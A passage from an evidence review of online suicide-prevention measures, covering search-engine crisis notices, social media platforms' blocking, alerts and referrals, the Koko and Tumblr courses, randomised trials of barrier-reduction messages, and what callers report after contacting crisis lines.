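The toolbar data offered a better test, because they also covered Google, which did display notices in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Chinese queries were ones that triggered Google's notice at the time, so the later finding that Google displayed no notices for Chinese searches in Hong Kong doesn't undermine the comparison. These are the shares of people who searched about suicide again:

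| Place | Bing | Google | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (notices on both) | 46.7% | 49.8% | .20 |
| United Kingdom (notices on both) | 45.7% | 50.8% | .27 |
| Hong Kong (notices on Google only) | 69.6% | 75.0% | .67 |
| Taiwan (notices on Google only) | 80.1% | 75.5% | .31 |

The paper doesn't give the number of people behind each percentage, but the numbers can nearly be worked out from the percentages. In Hong Kong, the figures for all the searches fit 23 Bing users and 28 Google users. In Taiwan, they fit 156 and 188. So the Hong Kong comparison is between 16 of 23 Bing users and 21 of 28 Google users. Its confidence interval runs from about 19 percentage points fewer repeat searchers on Google to about 30 points more, which is too wide to show whether Google users were more or less likely to search again.

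The data from Taiwan are more informative. Google users there were 4.6 percentage points less likely than Bing users to search again, with an interval from about 13 points less likely to 4 points more likely. In the United States, where both search engines displayed notices, Google users were 3.1 points more likely to search again, which suggests that the two search engines attracted somewhat different people. If Google and Bing users differed in the same way in Taiwan, the notice might have reduced repeat searching by nearly 8 points, with an interval from roughly an 18-point reduction to a 2-point increase. This hints at a benefit, but it depends on that assumption.

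The closest test of whether notices led people towards help was whether users later searched for prevention resources, such as the name of a hotline. Only four did: two Bing users and one Google user in Hong Kong, and one Google user and no Bing users in Taiwan.

The toolbar also recorded only one browser, so someone who saw a notice on a computer and then searched on a phone would appear to have stopped searching. Cheng and Yom-Tov acknowledge this limitation.

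### Whether the study found no harm and little benefit

The conclusion that notices do no harm rests mainly on findings that people did not click on more harmful pages or search more for methods. In Taiwan, 61.2% of Google users later searched for methods, compared with 63.5% of Bing users. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points lower on Google to about 8 points higher. The notice could therefore have cut method searches by a fifth, had no effect or raised them noticeably, so Cheng and Yom-Tov's finding of no harm does not rule harm out.

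Their other conclusion, that any benefit must be small, has the same weakness. A fall of 8 points in repeat searching would not be small for a box that costs almost nothing to display, and the Taiwanese data cannot exclude it. The study also provides no direct evidence on calls, which the notice is mainly meant to encourage. The researchers found no effect on later searches, but their data could have missed a worthwhile one.

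Their recommendation to keep displaying notices is still reasonable, because displaying them takes little effort and nothing in the data suggests serious harm. They also recommend moving prevention pages higher in the results, because people who saw more of these pages were more likely to search for prevention later (a hazard ratio of 1.18, or about 18% more likely at any given time). This could easily reflect who was searching, since a query that brings up mostly prevention pages probably comes from someone already interested in prevention. In the same data, seeing more prevention pages also went with slightly more searching for methods, which is hard to explain if the pages themselves were changing people's minds.

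### What has appeared since

There seems to be no later search-log study of crisis notices. In *Impact of online mental health screening tools*, Jacobson, Yom-Tov and colleagues used search behaviour to study a different intervention, online questionnaires that screen for mental illness. Many studies in the wider field compare total search volumes with national statistics, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*, a critical review, found few that follow individuals. Search totals can't show whether people who saw a notice behaved differently from those who did not.

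The companies that hold the individual records have released very little. The figures most often repeated are from 2010. About a week after Google's box appeared, the Lifeline's director, John Draper, told Heussner that it had increased traffic to the line by 10 percent, "an extra 700 people that we could attribute at least in part" to Google. Google's American announcement that November reported the 9 percent rise without saying outright that the box had caused it. The British announcement, Google's *Help for those searching for information about suicide* (2010), went further, saying that "the implementation of this feature saw a 9% increase in calls". Thirteen years later, Onie and colleagues cited Heussner's report as showing that notices had increased calls by 10 percent in some cases. The claim became more causal as it was repeated, although nobody had added a comparison group.

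Google's more recent *More mental health resources for the moments you need them* says that donated search ads for the World Health Organization's mental health guides reached more than 14 million people and brought one million visits to its website. About one visit for every 14 people reached is a high rate of interest, but the guides are general and a visit is not a contact with a crisis service. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published how often people click on the suicide box, how often they tap the number, or how either figure changed after a redesign. Microsoft did allow research on its logs. Yom-Tov worked at Microsoft Research, and the company provided the Bing records for both the mouse-tracking study and the study of later searches.

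## What social media platforms have tried

Social networks host posts and videos and can message their users, so they can do more than a search engine, which can place a notice above its results but controls little else that people see. Besides showing notices, the large platforms have tried hiding search results, writing to people who have posted about suicide, and alerting parents or the emergency services. They have published counts of some of their actions, but apparently nothing on how many people contacted a crisis line as a result. The more useful evidence comes from researchers who have tested short self-help courses on social media.

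### When someone searches

According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), the company, which owns Instagram and Facebook, tries to block searches clearly associated with suicide or self-harm. A teenager who searches Instagram for "suicide" should see helplines and local organisations instead of posts. Meta also shows helplines for searches about mental health more broadly.

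In 2021, TikTok was directing people who searched for "#suicide" to local services such as Samaritans (TikTok, 2021). It had also begun adding optional videos in which users talked about their own mental health. According to its undated help page *Suicide & self-harm*, TikTok shows no self-harm content in response to related searches and gives regional hotline numbers.

Snapchat's search tool, Here For You, also responds to searches about anxiety, depression and grief. John (2025) reported in *Snapchat Launches 'Here For You' Canada for Young Users* that it reached Canada in November 2025, after six other countries. YouTube's panels originally appeared only in search results. Stovezky, a YouTube product manager, announced that they would also appear on the page where people watch videos, because users spend most of their time there. YouTube bases the panels on the current search or video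 and ignores the person's history, so someone who has searched about suicide every night for a month sees the same panel as someone searching about it for the first time.

When a platform blocks a search and shows a helpline instead, the person also misses posts that might have made things worse or, in some cases, better. If people did better after a blocked search, the helpline might have played no part in the improvement.

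An interstitial that people can click past is also hard to evaluate because the easiest measure, how many people turn back, doesn't show whether they sought help. Someone who stops at YouTube's pause page may have called a crisis line, opened a different site or put the phone down. Someone who continues to the results may have saved the number first. Evidence about warning screens over distressing pictures would apply only partly, because those screens are meant to help people avoid something, while a crisis notice is also meant to get them to contact someone.

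Blocking a search also doesn't determine what the person sees next. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) examined 8,727 videos that TikTok recommended after searches about mental health. When an account engaged with mental health videos, they soon made up about 45% of its daily recommendations. Avoiding them or watching passively reduced the share to between 11% and 20%. Searches for help led to more potentially supportive videos, but a small share were still potentially harmful, including some about suicide or self-harm. Someone could therefore see a helpline on the search page and harmful videos in their feed on the same day.

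### When someone posts

Facebook's 2011 system did nothing unless a friend reported the post. Meta now also uses software to look for signs of distress, including worried comments from other people. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes the process for Facebook and Instagram:

1. Another user reports a post or live video, or the software flags it.
2. An AI system puts the reports in order of urgency.
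3. A member of staff reviews the report.
4. Meta may send the person support resources or, if the danger seems imminent, contact the emergency services.

Many other platforms also let users report a worrying post. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media*, a guide for people worried about someone online, describes what happens next:

| Platform | Response to a report |
|---|---|
| Reddit | Contacts the person confidentially to connect them with counsellors at Crisis Text Line |
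| X | Sends the person a direct message with the 988 number |
| YouTube | Reviews the video and may send the uploader the 988 number |
| Discord, Snapchat and Twitch | Review the content and connect the person with support |
| Tumblr | No longer responds directly to reports of suicide or self-harm |

People who know the poster can recognise danger that a list of keywords would miss. Two of 988 Lifeline's four examples of worrying posts don't mention suicide. In one, a parent struggling with the cost of a daughter's illness writes, "I feel hopeless with all of this". But reporting depends on somebody seeing the post and deciding to act.

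TikTok also shows a helpline to people who report content. TikTok (2025) announced in June that it would extend this feature across Africa, after introducing it in France and then other European countries. It covers reports of hate and harassment as well as suicide and self-harm. The helpline may help someone upset by what they have seen, but the person who posted it might never see the number. Most of the African services TikTok listed are children's helplines, which may not suit an adult.

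Messaging people who have posted about suicide is common practice, but there is little research on it. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts and behaviors*, a scoping review of 24 studies, found three on messages to people whose online activity suggested they were at risk. Two of those concerned social media posts and the third an online self-assessment.

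### Alerts to parents and emergency services

In 2026 Instagram began alerting parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period. The parent gets an email, text or WhatsApp message and a notification in the app, with advice on how to talk to the teenager. The alerts became available worldwide in August. *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens' suicide, self-harm searches* (Broderick, 2026) reports that by late October they also covered Facebook searches. In July Meta (2026) added alerts about teenagers' conversations with its AI assistant. Staff review each conversation that the software flags and alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

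Instagram waits for "a few searches" before alerting a parent because too many unnecessary alerts could make them less useful. A mistaken alert also does more harm than an unneeded notice, since a student researching an essay may struggle to reassure a frightened parent.

The alerts go only to parents who have enrolled in supervision (Ortutay, 2026), which may greatly limit their reach. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared what Meta and TikTok tell European regulators with internal documents released in American lawsuits. They found that safety tools, including parental controls, often had adoption rates below 2% among minors. If 2% of teenagers were under supervision, only about 20 of every 1,000 who searched repeatedly for suicide terms would have a parent who could receive an alert. Those parents might also be the ones already paying the most attention.

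Meta tells teenagers with supervised accounts that the alerts to parents are coming. Some will be relieved that a parent may find out without them having to raise the subject. Others may search elsewhere, where there may be no alert or crisis notice. A drop in Instagram searches after the alerts began could reflect either response, so Meta would need to ask families what happened next.

In the most urgent cases, Meta asks emergency services to check on the person's welfare. It made more than 19,000 of these referrals worldwide in 2025 and is building a way to do the same for conversations with its AI assistant. The total doesn't show how often responders found the person, how many of those they found were in danger, or whether the visits helped.

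### What the platforms have published

That count of referrals is the most specific figure Meta gives for its response to suicide risk. Meta also says its alerts to emergency services "have saved lives". Some probably have, but Meta gives no follow-up data to show how many. TikTok called its French helpline pilot "successful" without giving any figures. Stovezky's prediction of a "big increase in the visibility" of YouTube's panels concerns only how many people could see them.

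Snap, the company behind Snapchat, publishes more detailed counts. In the second half of 2025 it received 356,875 reports about self-harm and suicide and took 39,437 enforcement actions involving 34,950 accounts, typically within about a minute. These figures show how much moderation Snap did and how fast, but not whether anyone it responded to got help.

European law seems to require more. The Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to assess the risks they create, including those to mental health, and to adopt "effective" measures against them. Yet Chapman and Steinberg found that the first two years of assessments included no metrics for judging whether the measures worked. The companies can produce such metrics. Meta's staff correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break.

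### Short courses on Tumblr

Offering some help on the platform itself avoids the problem of getting people to call. Koko, a nonprofit that provides online mental health support, did this on Tumblr, a blogging and social networking site. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) evaluated three of Koko's courses, each designed to take five to eight minutes. Morris worked at Koko, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

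Tumblr used more than 1,300 keywords to recognise searches about mental health, including slang and deliberate misspellings. People who made these searches saw a screen with links to services such as the Lifeline and received a direct message from a chatbot, Kokobot. Anyone who replied could describe a recent bad experience, and software then directed them to peer support, a crisis line or a course. People who disclosed self-harm saw both crisis lines from around the world and a link to the self-harm course.

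Project ABC asked people to plan an activity that mattered to them, such as seeing friends. REFRAME taught them to look at a stressful situation in a different way. Project SAVE, for teenagers who harm themselves, suggested other ways of coping. These are the results from March 2021 to February 2022:

| Course | Times started | Times finished | Measure | Average before | Average after | Effect size |
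|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 14,434 | 3,679 (25%) | Hopelessness (1 to 4) | 2.60 | 2.16 | 0.81 |
| REFRAME | 1,498 | 848 (57%) | Hopelessness (1 to 4) | 2.86 | 2.31 | 0.88 |
| SAVE | 2,961 | 1,652 (56%) | Self-hate (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 5.07 | 0.67 |
| SAVE | as above | as above | Desire to stop self-harm (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 2.97 | 0.40 |

All four changes were improvements, and none is likely to be due to chance. The effect sizes look large partly because Dobias and colleagues divided the average change by how much the change varied from person to person. Dividing it instead by the spread of scores before the course, which is closer to how people usually picture an effect size, gives 0.56, 0.74, 0.49 and 0.28.

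The more serious problem is that the courses had no comparison group. People tend to search for help when they feel especially bad, and many would feel somewhat better a few minutes later anyway. Some may also have given more hopeful answers the second time because they had just finished a course that encouraged hope.

The results also leave out everyone who stopped partway, because the software recorded answers only from people who finished. Of 18,893 starts, 12,714 did not lead to a completed course. (The paper's discussion gives "18,800" views, but that figure matches the starts. People opened the first pages 23,859 times.) If hopelessness did not change among those who left Project ABC, the average fall among everyone who started it was about 0.11 points, a quarter of the fall among those who finished. If hopelessness rose by an average of 0.15 points among those who left, there was no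 overall improvement.

Project ABC's completion rate may be low because Tumblr advertised the course to its users for about three months, so many of those who started it had probably not searched for anything related to a crisis. Tumblr did not advertise the other two courses, so they are a better guide to how people respond after a search. More than half of those who started these courses finished them, a high rate for self-help without a therapist. But the published counts include only people who opened a course. Without knowing how many people searched or received Kokobot's message, we can't tell what share of them the courses reached.

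Earlier randomised trials are stronger evidence that the courses did some good. In a trial of 2,452 adolescents, the original 20- to 30-minute version of Project ABC reduced hopelessness immediately and depressive symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive control programme. In a trial of 565 teenagers, the 30-minute version of Project SAVE reduced self-hatred and increased the desire to stop self-harm, also compared with an active alternative. Dobias and colleagues argue that the short versions work about as well as the full-length courses, because the changes on Tumblr were about as large as those in an earlier study of the longer versions. Both studies only compared people before and after the courses, so natural recovery could have contributed to both results.

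None of this shows an effect on suicide. The question about stopping self-harm covered only people hurting themselves "without wanting to die", and the study did not measure suicidal thoughts, later attempts or calls to a crisis line. It also included few boys, as only 27 of the 1,194 teenagers in the Project SAVE sample gave their gender simply as male.

Still, a course of this kind might reach teenagers whom other measures put off. Dobias and colleagues point out that many teenagers fear a parent or carer will become involved without their consent. Unlike parental alerts, the Tumblr courses were anonymous, but this also made it harder to learn what happened to people afterwards.

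### Testing courses against other kinds of help

In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised test of a single-session course embedded in social media. They noted that many platforms automatically give hotline numbers to people who search or post about suicide, but that little research had examined whether young people use them. They asked whether another way of offering resources might do more to increase hope and help-seeking. Three of the four researchers had carried out the Tumblr study. One of them, Morris, had also worked with Jaroszewski and Nock on an earlier trial among users of Koko's own app, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*.

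Random assignment accounts for natural recovery, but researchers still have to decide what counts as "uptake". To show that a course leads to more contacts, they would need evidence of actual calls, texts or chats from both groups, rather than clicks or self-reports.

*Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Manon and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned French trial that will compare professional support through social media with providing resources to young people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If professional support works better, platforms will have a reason to offer more than a list of services. The trial can't show whether the list itself helps, because it has no group that receives nothing.

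## Whether referrals lead to contact with a crisis line

Premise 3 holds only if notices lead people to call, text or chat with a crisis line when they otherwise would not have. No published trial seems to have tested this directly, by showing a notice to some people in danger and nothing to others. The closest evidence comes from two randomised trials of a barrier reduction message, a short message that asks why someone would not use a crisis line and answers the reason they give. Everyone in both trials got a referral, and some also got the message. In one trial, people who got the message were more likely to say later that they had used a crisis service, but in the other they were no more likely to follow a link to one.

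### The Koko trial

Jaroszewski and colleagues ran their trial in August and September 2017 on Koko's app, where people described stressful situations and other users helped them see those situations differently. The app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions at sign-up. The versions differed only for people whose posts later suggested a crisis.

Koko used machine-learning classifiers to find those posts by detecting signs that someone might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm from themselves or an abuser. If the classifiers were more than 95% confident that a post described a crisis, Koko treated it as one without human review. Otherwise, three trained moderators reviewed the post, usually within two minutes. In a test on more than 10,000 posts that people had already labelled, the classifiers identified 64% of crisis posts and wrongly flagged 2% of the others.

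In that test, 90% of the flagged posts described real crises, but this figure depends on how common crises are. If only 5% of posts described a crisis, about 63% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. In the trial, Koko flagged 1,580 people, or 5.4% of those who posted, and 65.5% of them agreed that they were in crisis. About half of the rest said the software had made a mistake, and the other half said they were writing about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues kept all 1,580 in the trial, because a person who fears a visit from the police might deny being in crisis.

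Only about a third of the 1,580 participants said that suicidal thoughts were their main problem. Others named self-injury, an eating disorder or abuse, so the trial tested crisis referrals in general.

Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 people in the control group then returned to the app. The app asked the 775 people in the message group how likely they were to try the services. Those who answered "very likely" returned to the app, so as not to delay them. The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not using a crisis service, and tapping a reason brought up a reply of a few sentences. For example, people who feared that a call would bring the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

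Five hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who answered, 48.9% of the message group (159 of 325) and 39.8% of the control group (130 of 327) said yes. The paper's abstract gives the relative increase, 23%. The absolute difference is about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 17). If the difference is real, about one more person reported trying a service for every 11 who got the message.

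Only 21.8% of the message group's respondents had said they were very likely to use the services. Of these, 69.0% reported using one, compared with 43.3% of the other respondents. But the others were so much more numerous that they made up about 110 of the 159 people who reported using a service.

### What the missing answers could hide

Most people never answered the follow-up question: 450 in the message group and 478 in the control group. The result depends on what they did:

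| Assumption about people who didn't answer | Used a service, message group | Used a service, control group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate as those in their group who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% | +9 |
| None used a service | 20.5% | 16.1% | +4 |
| All in the message group did, none in the control group | 78.6% | 16.1% | +62 |
| None in the message group did, all in the control group | 20.5% | 75.5% | −55 |

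The paper reports the rates in the second row as its analysis of everyone flagged. It gives their ratio as 1.20, but 20.5% divided by 16.1% is about 1.27. The last two rows are the best and worst cases for the message. Neither is believable, but they show that the answers alone can't prove the message helped.

A much smaller imbalance than the worst case would cancel the benefit. If 20% of the non-respondents in the message group and 27% of those in the control group used a service, the overall rates in the two groups would be equal. A gap like that could arise if people who read the replies but didn't call were embarrassed to say so and ignored the follow-up. Jaroszewski and colleagues found no clear differences at the start between people who answered and people who didn't, and filling in the missing answers statistically gave nearly the same result. That is somewhat reassuring, but the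 statistical method can only use what the app recorded, which didn't include embarrassment.

The answers may also be unreliable. The message group had just had an exchange that made it obvious which answer Koko hoped for, and "tried" could mean anything from a long conversation to opening a website. In both groups, the service is listed as "unknown" for more than 40% of the people who reported using one. If we count only those recorded as using a crisis text line or a suicide hotline, the rates are about 24% with the message and 19% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

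Oddly, 40.7% of people who had told Koko they were not in crisis later reported using a crisis service, close to the overall rate of 44%. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had been in crisis after all, but it is equally possible that some reported using a service without having contacted one.

### The Dutch trial

The second trial, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024), tested tailored messages on the website of 113, the Dutch national suicide prevention line, and recorded what people did on the screen. About 3,800 people a month take the site's anonymous self-test, which scores the severity of suicidal thoughts from 0 to 50. A score of 21 or more counts as severe.

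Between October and December 2022, the site invited people taking the test to join the study. Those with severe thoughts who did not say they were "very likely" to contact 113 could enter the trial, and 1,222 did. They all answered a question about why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The 612 people in the control group then read general advice much like the site's usual text, while the 610 in the message group read advice written for the reason they had chosen, with one quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. At the end, everyone chose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

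Among those who finished, 33.1% of the message group (122 of 369) and 35.7% of the control group (144 of 403) chose the helpline. After adjustment for age, gender and other differences, the odds ratio was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18), so the tailored message might have cut the odds of choosing the helpline by about a third or raised them by nearly a fifth. Results were much the same for men, whom 113 particularly wanted to reach. Among people in their forties, fifties and sixties, 32% of the message group chose the helpline, compared with 27% of the control group, but with only 172 people in this age range, the difference could easily be due to chance.

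Leaving out the people who dropped out could make the message look more effective than it was, because more people left the message group (40%) than the control group (34%). Some may have left because the text was longer. When everyone randomised is counted, 20.0% of the message group and 23.5% of the control group finished the study and used the link. The confidence interval for this difference runs from about 8 percentage points lower with the message to 1 point higher.

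This treats dropouts as people who didn't use the link. That assumption is safer here than in the Koko trial, where someone who ignored the follow-up could have called a crisis line without Koko knowing. Anyone who closed the Dutch page before the last screen never reached the button. However, the site recorded a choice of button for 832 people, and the main analysis covers only the 772 who answered every question, so some of the other 60 may have used the link. Unless those who did were mostly in the message group, the message is unlikely to have greatly increased immediate use of the link.

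### Intentions rose but clicks did not

The tailored messages did make people say they were more likely to contact 113. Before the trial, both groups rated this likelihood at about 2.4 on a five-point scale. Afterwards the average was 2.78 in the message group and 2.55 in the control group, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Van der Burgt called this "encouraging" and suggested that people might contact the line later, but the study couldn't check because 113's services are anonymous.

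Even taken at face value, the rise in intention is small. People who rated themselves one point more likely at the start had 23% higher odds of using the link. If the extra 0.22 points from the message had the same effect, link use would rise from 35.7% to about 36.8%, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect. So the message may have led to a few later calls, but the rise in stated likelihood gives no reason to expect many.

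113's trial would have looked successful if it had measured only intentions. The Koko result also relies on self-report, but people were reporting something they said they had already done. That is better evidence than a stated intention, though a wish to please can distort both.

Both results could also be right. The Koko trial gave people several hours to act, while the Dutch trial measured only the next click, and some people may need time before they are ready to talk. The control groups also differed. Koko asked only the message group how likely they were to use a service and what might stop them. In the Dutch trial, everyone answered both questions, and only the advice that followed was different. If being asked prompts people to act, only the Koko trial would show a benefit.

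One result from the Koko trial fits this explanation. Reported use of a service did not detectably differ with the reasons people explored or the number of replies they read, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the question alone may have had an effect, and recommend asking it of both groups in future trials.

Every group in both trials received a referral, so neither trial measured the effect of the referral itself. A company that shows a plain crisis notice can't cite the 23% increase as evidence that the notice works, because that figure compares a referral plus a message with a referral alone.

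### Putting the link in front of people

In the Dutch trial, about a third of the people who finished used the direct link, while fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the page about contacting 113. The trial was not designed to test this difference. If everyone who dropped out is counted as not using the link, the share in the trial falls to 22%, which is still more than twice the share for the ordinary self-test. The trial had also excluded the people who said they were most likely to call.

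People weren't randomly assigned to the ordinary test or the trial, so the gap has several possible causes. Trial participants had volunteered to answer extra questions. They all had severe suicidal thoughts, compared with about 70% of ordinary test-takers. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if only people with severe thoughts went on from the ordinary test to the contact page, fewer than about 14% of test-takers with such thoughts would be doing so. Trial participants had also just thought about what was holding them back. Finally, they had to choose between "exit" and "helpline", whereas an ordinary visitor could close the page.

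The wording of the advice is probably not the cause, because the control group read nearly the same text as ordinary visitors and used the link slightly more than the message group did. If the button is responsible, 113 could gain more from moving a link than from rewriting its advice. It could test this by randomly showing half of its ordinary test-takers the two-button screen. Most clicks in the American ad campaign did not lead to a contact, so 113 would also need to count the conversations that followed.

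### Why people don't call

Both trials also collected reasons for not using a crisis line. The Koko figures cover people in the message group who were reluctant to use a service and answered the follow-up. These people could choose several reasons. The Dutch figures combine both groups, and each person chose one reason.

| Trial | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Koko | Just want to chat | 53.1% |
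| Koko | Don't want the police called | 42.5% |
| Koko | Thoughts are too intense | 30.7% |
| Koko | Don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Koko | Don't have a phone | 13.7% |
| 113 | Problems aren't serious enough | 27.1% |
| 113 | 113 can't help | 20.6% |
| 113 | Scared to talk about feelings | 18.9% |
| 113 | Would rather solve it alone | 12.3% |
| 113 | Scared that people will find out | 11.0% |
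| 113 | Other reasons | 10.1% |

In the Dutch trial, general advice worked at least as well as tailored replies, although there is a good argument for tailoring. Some people thought their problems were too small for a crisis line and others thought their feelings were too much for one, so a single sentence under a phone number is unlikely to persuade both groups.

The Koko menu left out one of the most common reasons. When Jaroszewski and colleagues analysed 245 earlier explanations from users, about 13% said they weren't really in danger and could handle things themselves. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people were wrong, and worried that contradicting them would feel dismissive. The Dutch messages did answer this objection, and people chose it more often than any other, even though everyone who chose it had scored above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts.

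In theory, barrier reduction messages work best when the barrier is a misunderstanding, but fear of the police is only partly a misunderstanding. Koko's figure of under 1% covers all cases, and the rate is presumably higher for callers in immediate danger, the people the message most needs to persuade. Some people's fear also comes from experience. For *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement with the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues (2026) interviewed three patients and seven staff at an American community mental health service for people with schizophrenia and related disorders. One participant described patients who avoided asking for help because they remembered police involvement and being restrained in hospital. A statistic may do little to reassure these patients, and a promise that it won't happen again could be false.

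Staff and patients also mentioned practical barriers. Some people had no reliable phone, and others could not tell that a crisis had begun. A text or web chat might help with the first problem, but not the second.

In a survey of 118 young adults in Oregon with suicidal thoughts and money worries, those who had never texted a crisis line doubted that it would work or felt embarrassed, according to MDedge. People who already saw a mental health professional, or had been in hospital before, were more likely to have texted one. Crisis text lines may therefore be missing people who have no other help.

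#### Help negation

People with suicidal thoughts often refuse or avoid help, a tendency psychologists call "help negation". One explanation is that the suicidal state itself makes help harder to accept. Distress can distort thinking, make past solutions harder to remember and strengthen the urge to withdraw, so that avoiding everyone seems like the best option. If that explanation is right, referrals would work worst for the people in most danger.

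The two trials give this idea little support. In the Koko trial, people with suicidal thoughts or a high risk rating were about as likely as others to say they would use a service, and the message seemed to work about equally well for them. In the Dutch trial, people with more severe thoughts were no less likely to use the link, but everyone in that trial had severe thoughts, so it couldn't compare them with people at lower risk. Jaroszewski and colleagues point out that high-risk users were slightly less likely to answer the follow-up, which might be a form of avoidance. The difference was small (50.6% of non-respondents were high-risk, compared with 45.8% of respondents) and may be due to chance.

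Help negation is still a reason to be cautious about pressing people to seek help. A second prompt might help someone overcome momentary avoidance, or it might annoy someone who has already said no. Neither trial compared one prompt with several.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The most direct follow-up to the Koko trial was discouraging. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, including Jaroszewski and Nock, adapted the trial's message for repeated use on a phone in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024). For two weeks, 74 American adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts received six short surveys a day. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, ResourceBot checked that they were in distress, offered crisis services, asked what might stop them from using one and replied to their answer.

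ResourceBot appeared 221 times, to 36 people. They opened it and responded 87% of the time, but nobody reported using a crisis service afterwards. The most common reasons for not using one were that they thought the services wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things alone, and that it would take too much time or effort.

Zero out of 36 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, which is still far below the 49% in the Koko trial. The low threshold probably explains some of the gap, because someone who rates their intent at 2 out of 10 may not need a crisis line right away. Coppersmith and colleagues had lowered the threshold so that more people could give feedback, after the tool appeared only twice in a small pilot. Participants also saw a reminder about crisis services at the end of every survey, which may have made another one easy to dismiss. The study had no control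 group, so it can't show whether ResourceBot changed anything, but it does show that people can engage readily with a barrier reduction message without contacting anyone.

Crisis Line Facilitation is a more intensive approach, in which a therapist talks with a patient about a past crisis and their reasons for not calling, then sits with them while they make a practice call. The VA Office of Research and Development's *Facilitating Use of the Veterans Crisis Line in High-Risk Patients* describes a randomised trial of this with about 300 American veterans in psychiatric hospital care after a suicidal crisis. None had used the Veterans Crisis Line in the previous year. The main outcome was how often they contacted the line over the next 12 months. This is much closer to premise 3 than a click or an intention, although it relied on the veterans' own memories.

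Bornheimer and colleagues write that, in research on this method, participants felt more comfortable and confident about calling and reported fewer suicide attempts. They don't say whether participants called more often. If attempts fell without a rise in calls, the benefit may have come from talking through a past crisis with a therapist, which an automatic notice can't offer.

A trial on RallyPoint, a social network for American service members and veterans, tested something closer to an online notice. Users saw an educational message meant to make them more likely to contact a suicide hotline or similar service when in distress. The trial is complete but enrolled only 29 people, according to Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials. Detecting a difference as large as the one in the Koko trial would take roughly 470 people in each group.

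There seems to be no randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the Koko result using a crisis line's own records. There is even less evidence on referrals from chatbots. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, who work at Crisis Text Line, found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend (*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, 2026). They cite one interview study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line after the chatbot referred them to one, and some found the referral itself distressing.

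## Whether crisis lines help the people who reach them

Even when a notice leads someone to contact a crisis line, the contact still has to lower their risk of suicide (premise 4). Most callers surveyed say the call helped, and a randomised trial of counsellor training suggests that what counsellors do affects how callers feel by the end. There is far less evidence about the following weeks and months. No study seems to have shown that calling an ordinary, public crisis line makes people less likely to attempt suicide.

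### What happens in a crisis contact

Someone who dials 988 chooses a service from a menu, and the network usually sends the call to a nearby centre. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires the counsellor to ask about suicide in every conversation. If the caller has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor assesses the danger by asking whether they want to die, whether they intend to act and are able to, and what might hold them back, such as close relationships.

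The counsellor also tries to calm the caller, work through the immediate problem and agree a safety plan. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025), about two-thirds of the callers interviewed said they had made a plan for any future crisis, and about half had received a referral to mental health services. Some centres also phone suicidal callers in the days after the call.

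Calls are short, averaging about 14 minutes in a typical state in July 2026. Volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a separate American service, receive 30 hours of training and exchange about 25 messages with each person, according to *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020).

If the counsellor thinks the caller is likely to attempt suicide very soon, the policy calls for the least invasive response that will keep them safe. Counsellors may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort. Gould, Lake and colleagues collected counsellors' reports on 491 such calls from 2012 in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016). On 44% of them, the caller agreed to do something to reduce the immediate risk, such as work on a safety plan. On 19%, the caller agreed to a visit from emergency services, and on 25%, the counsellor sent them without the caller's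 agreement. On 39% of calls, counsellors judged that the danger had eased enough to make a rescue unnecessary, but nobody checked those judgements against what happened later.

### What callers say afterwards

Gould and colleagues (2025) had counsellors at 12 centres ask 1,169 suicidal adults for permission to contact them, and 900 agreed. The researchers picked 642 of these and interviewed 437, on average 13 days after the call. Of those interviewed, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 71.7% said it had helped a lot. When asked how far it had stopped them from killing themselves, 69.6% said "a lot" and 18.5% said "a little". However, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again since the call.

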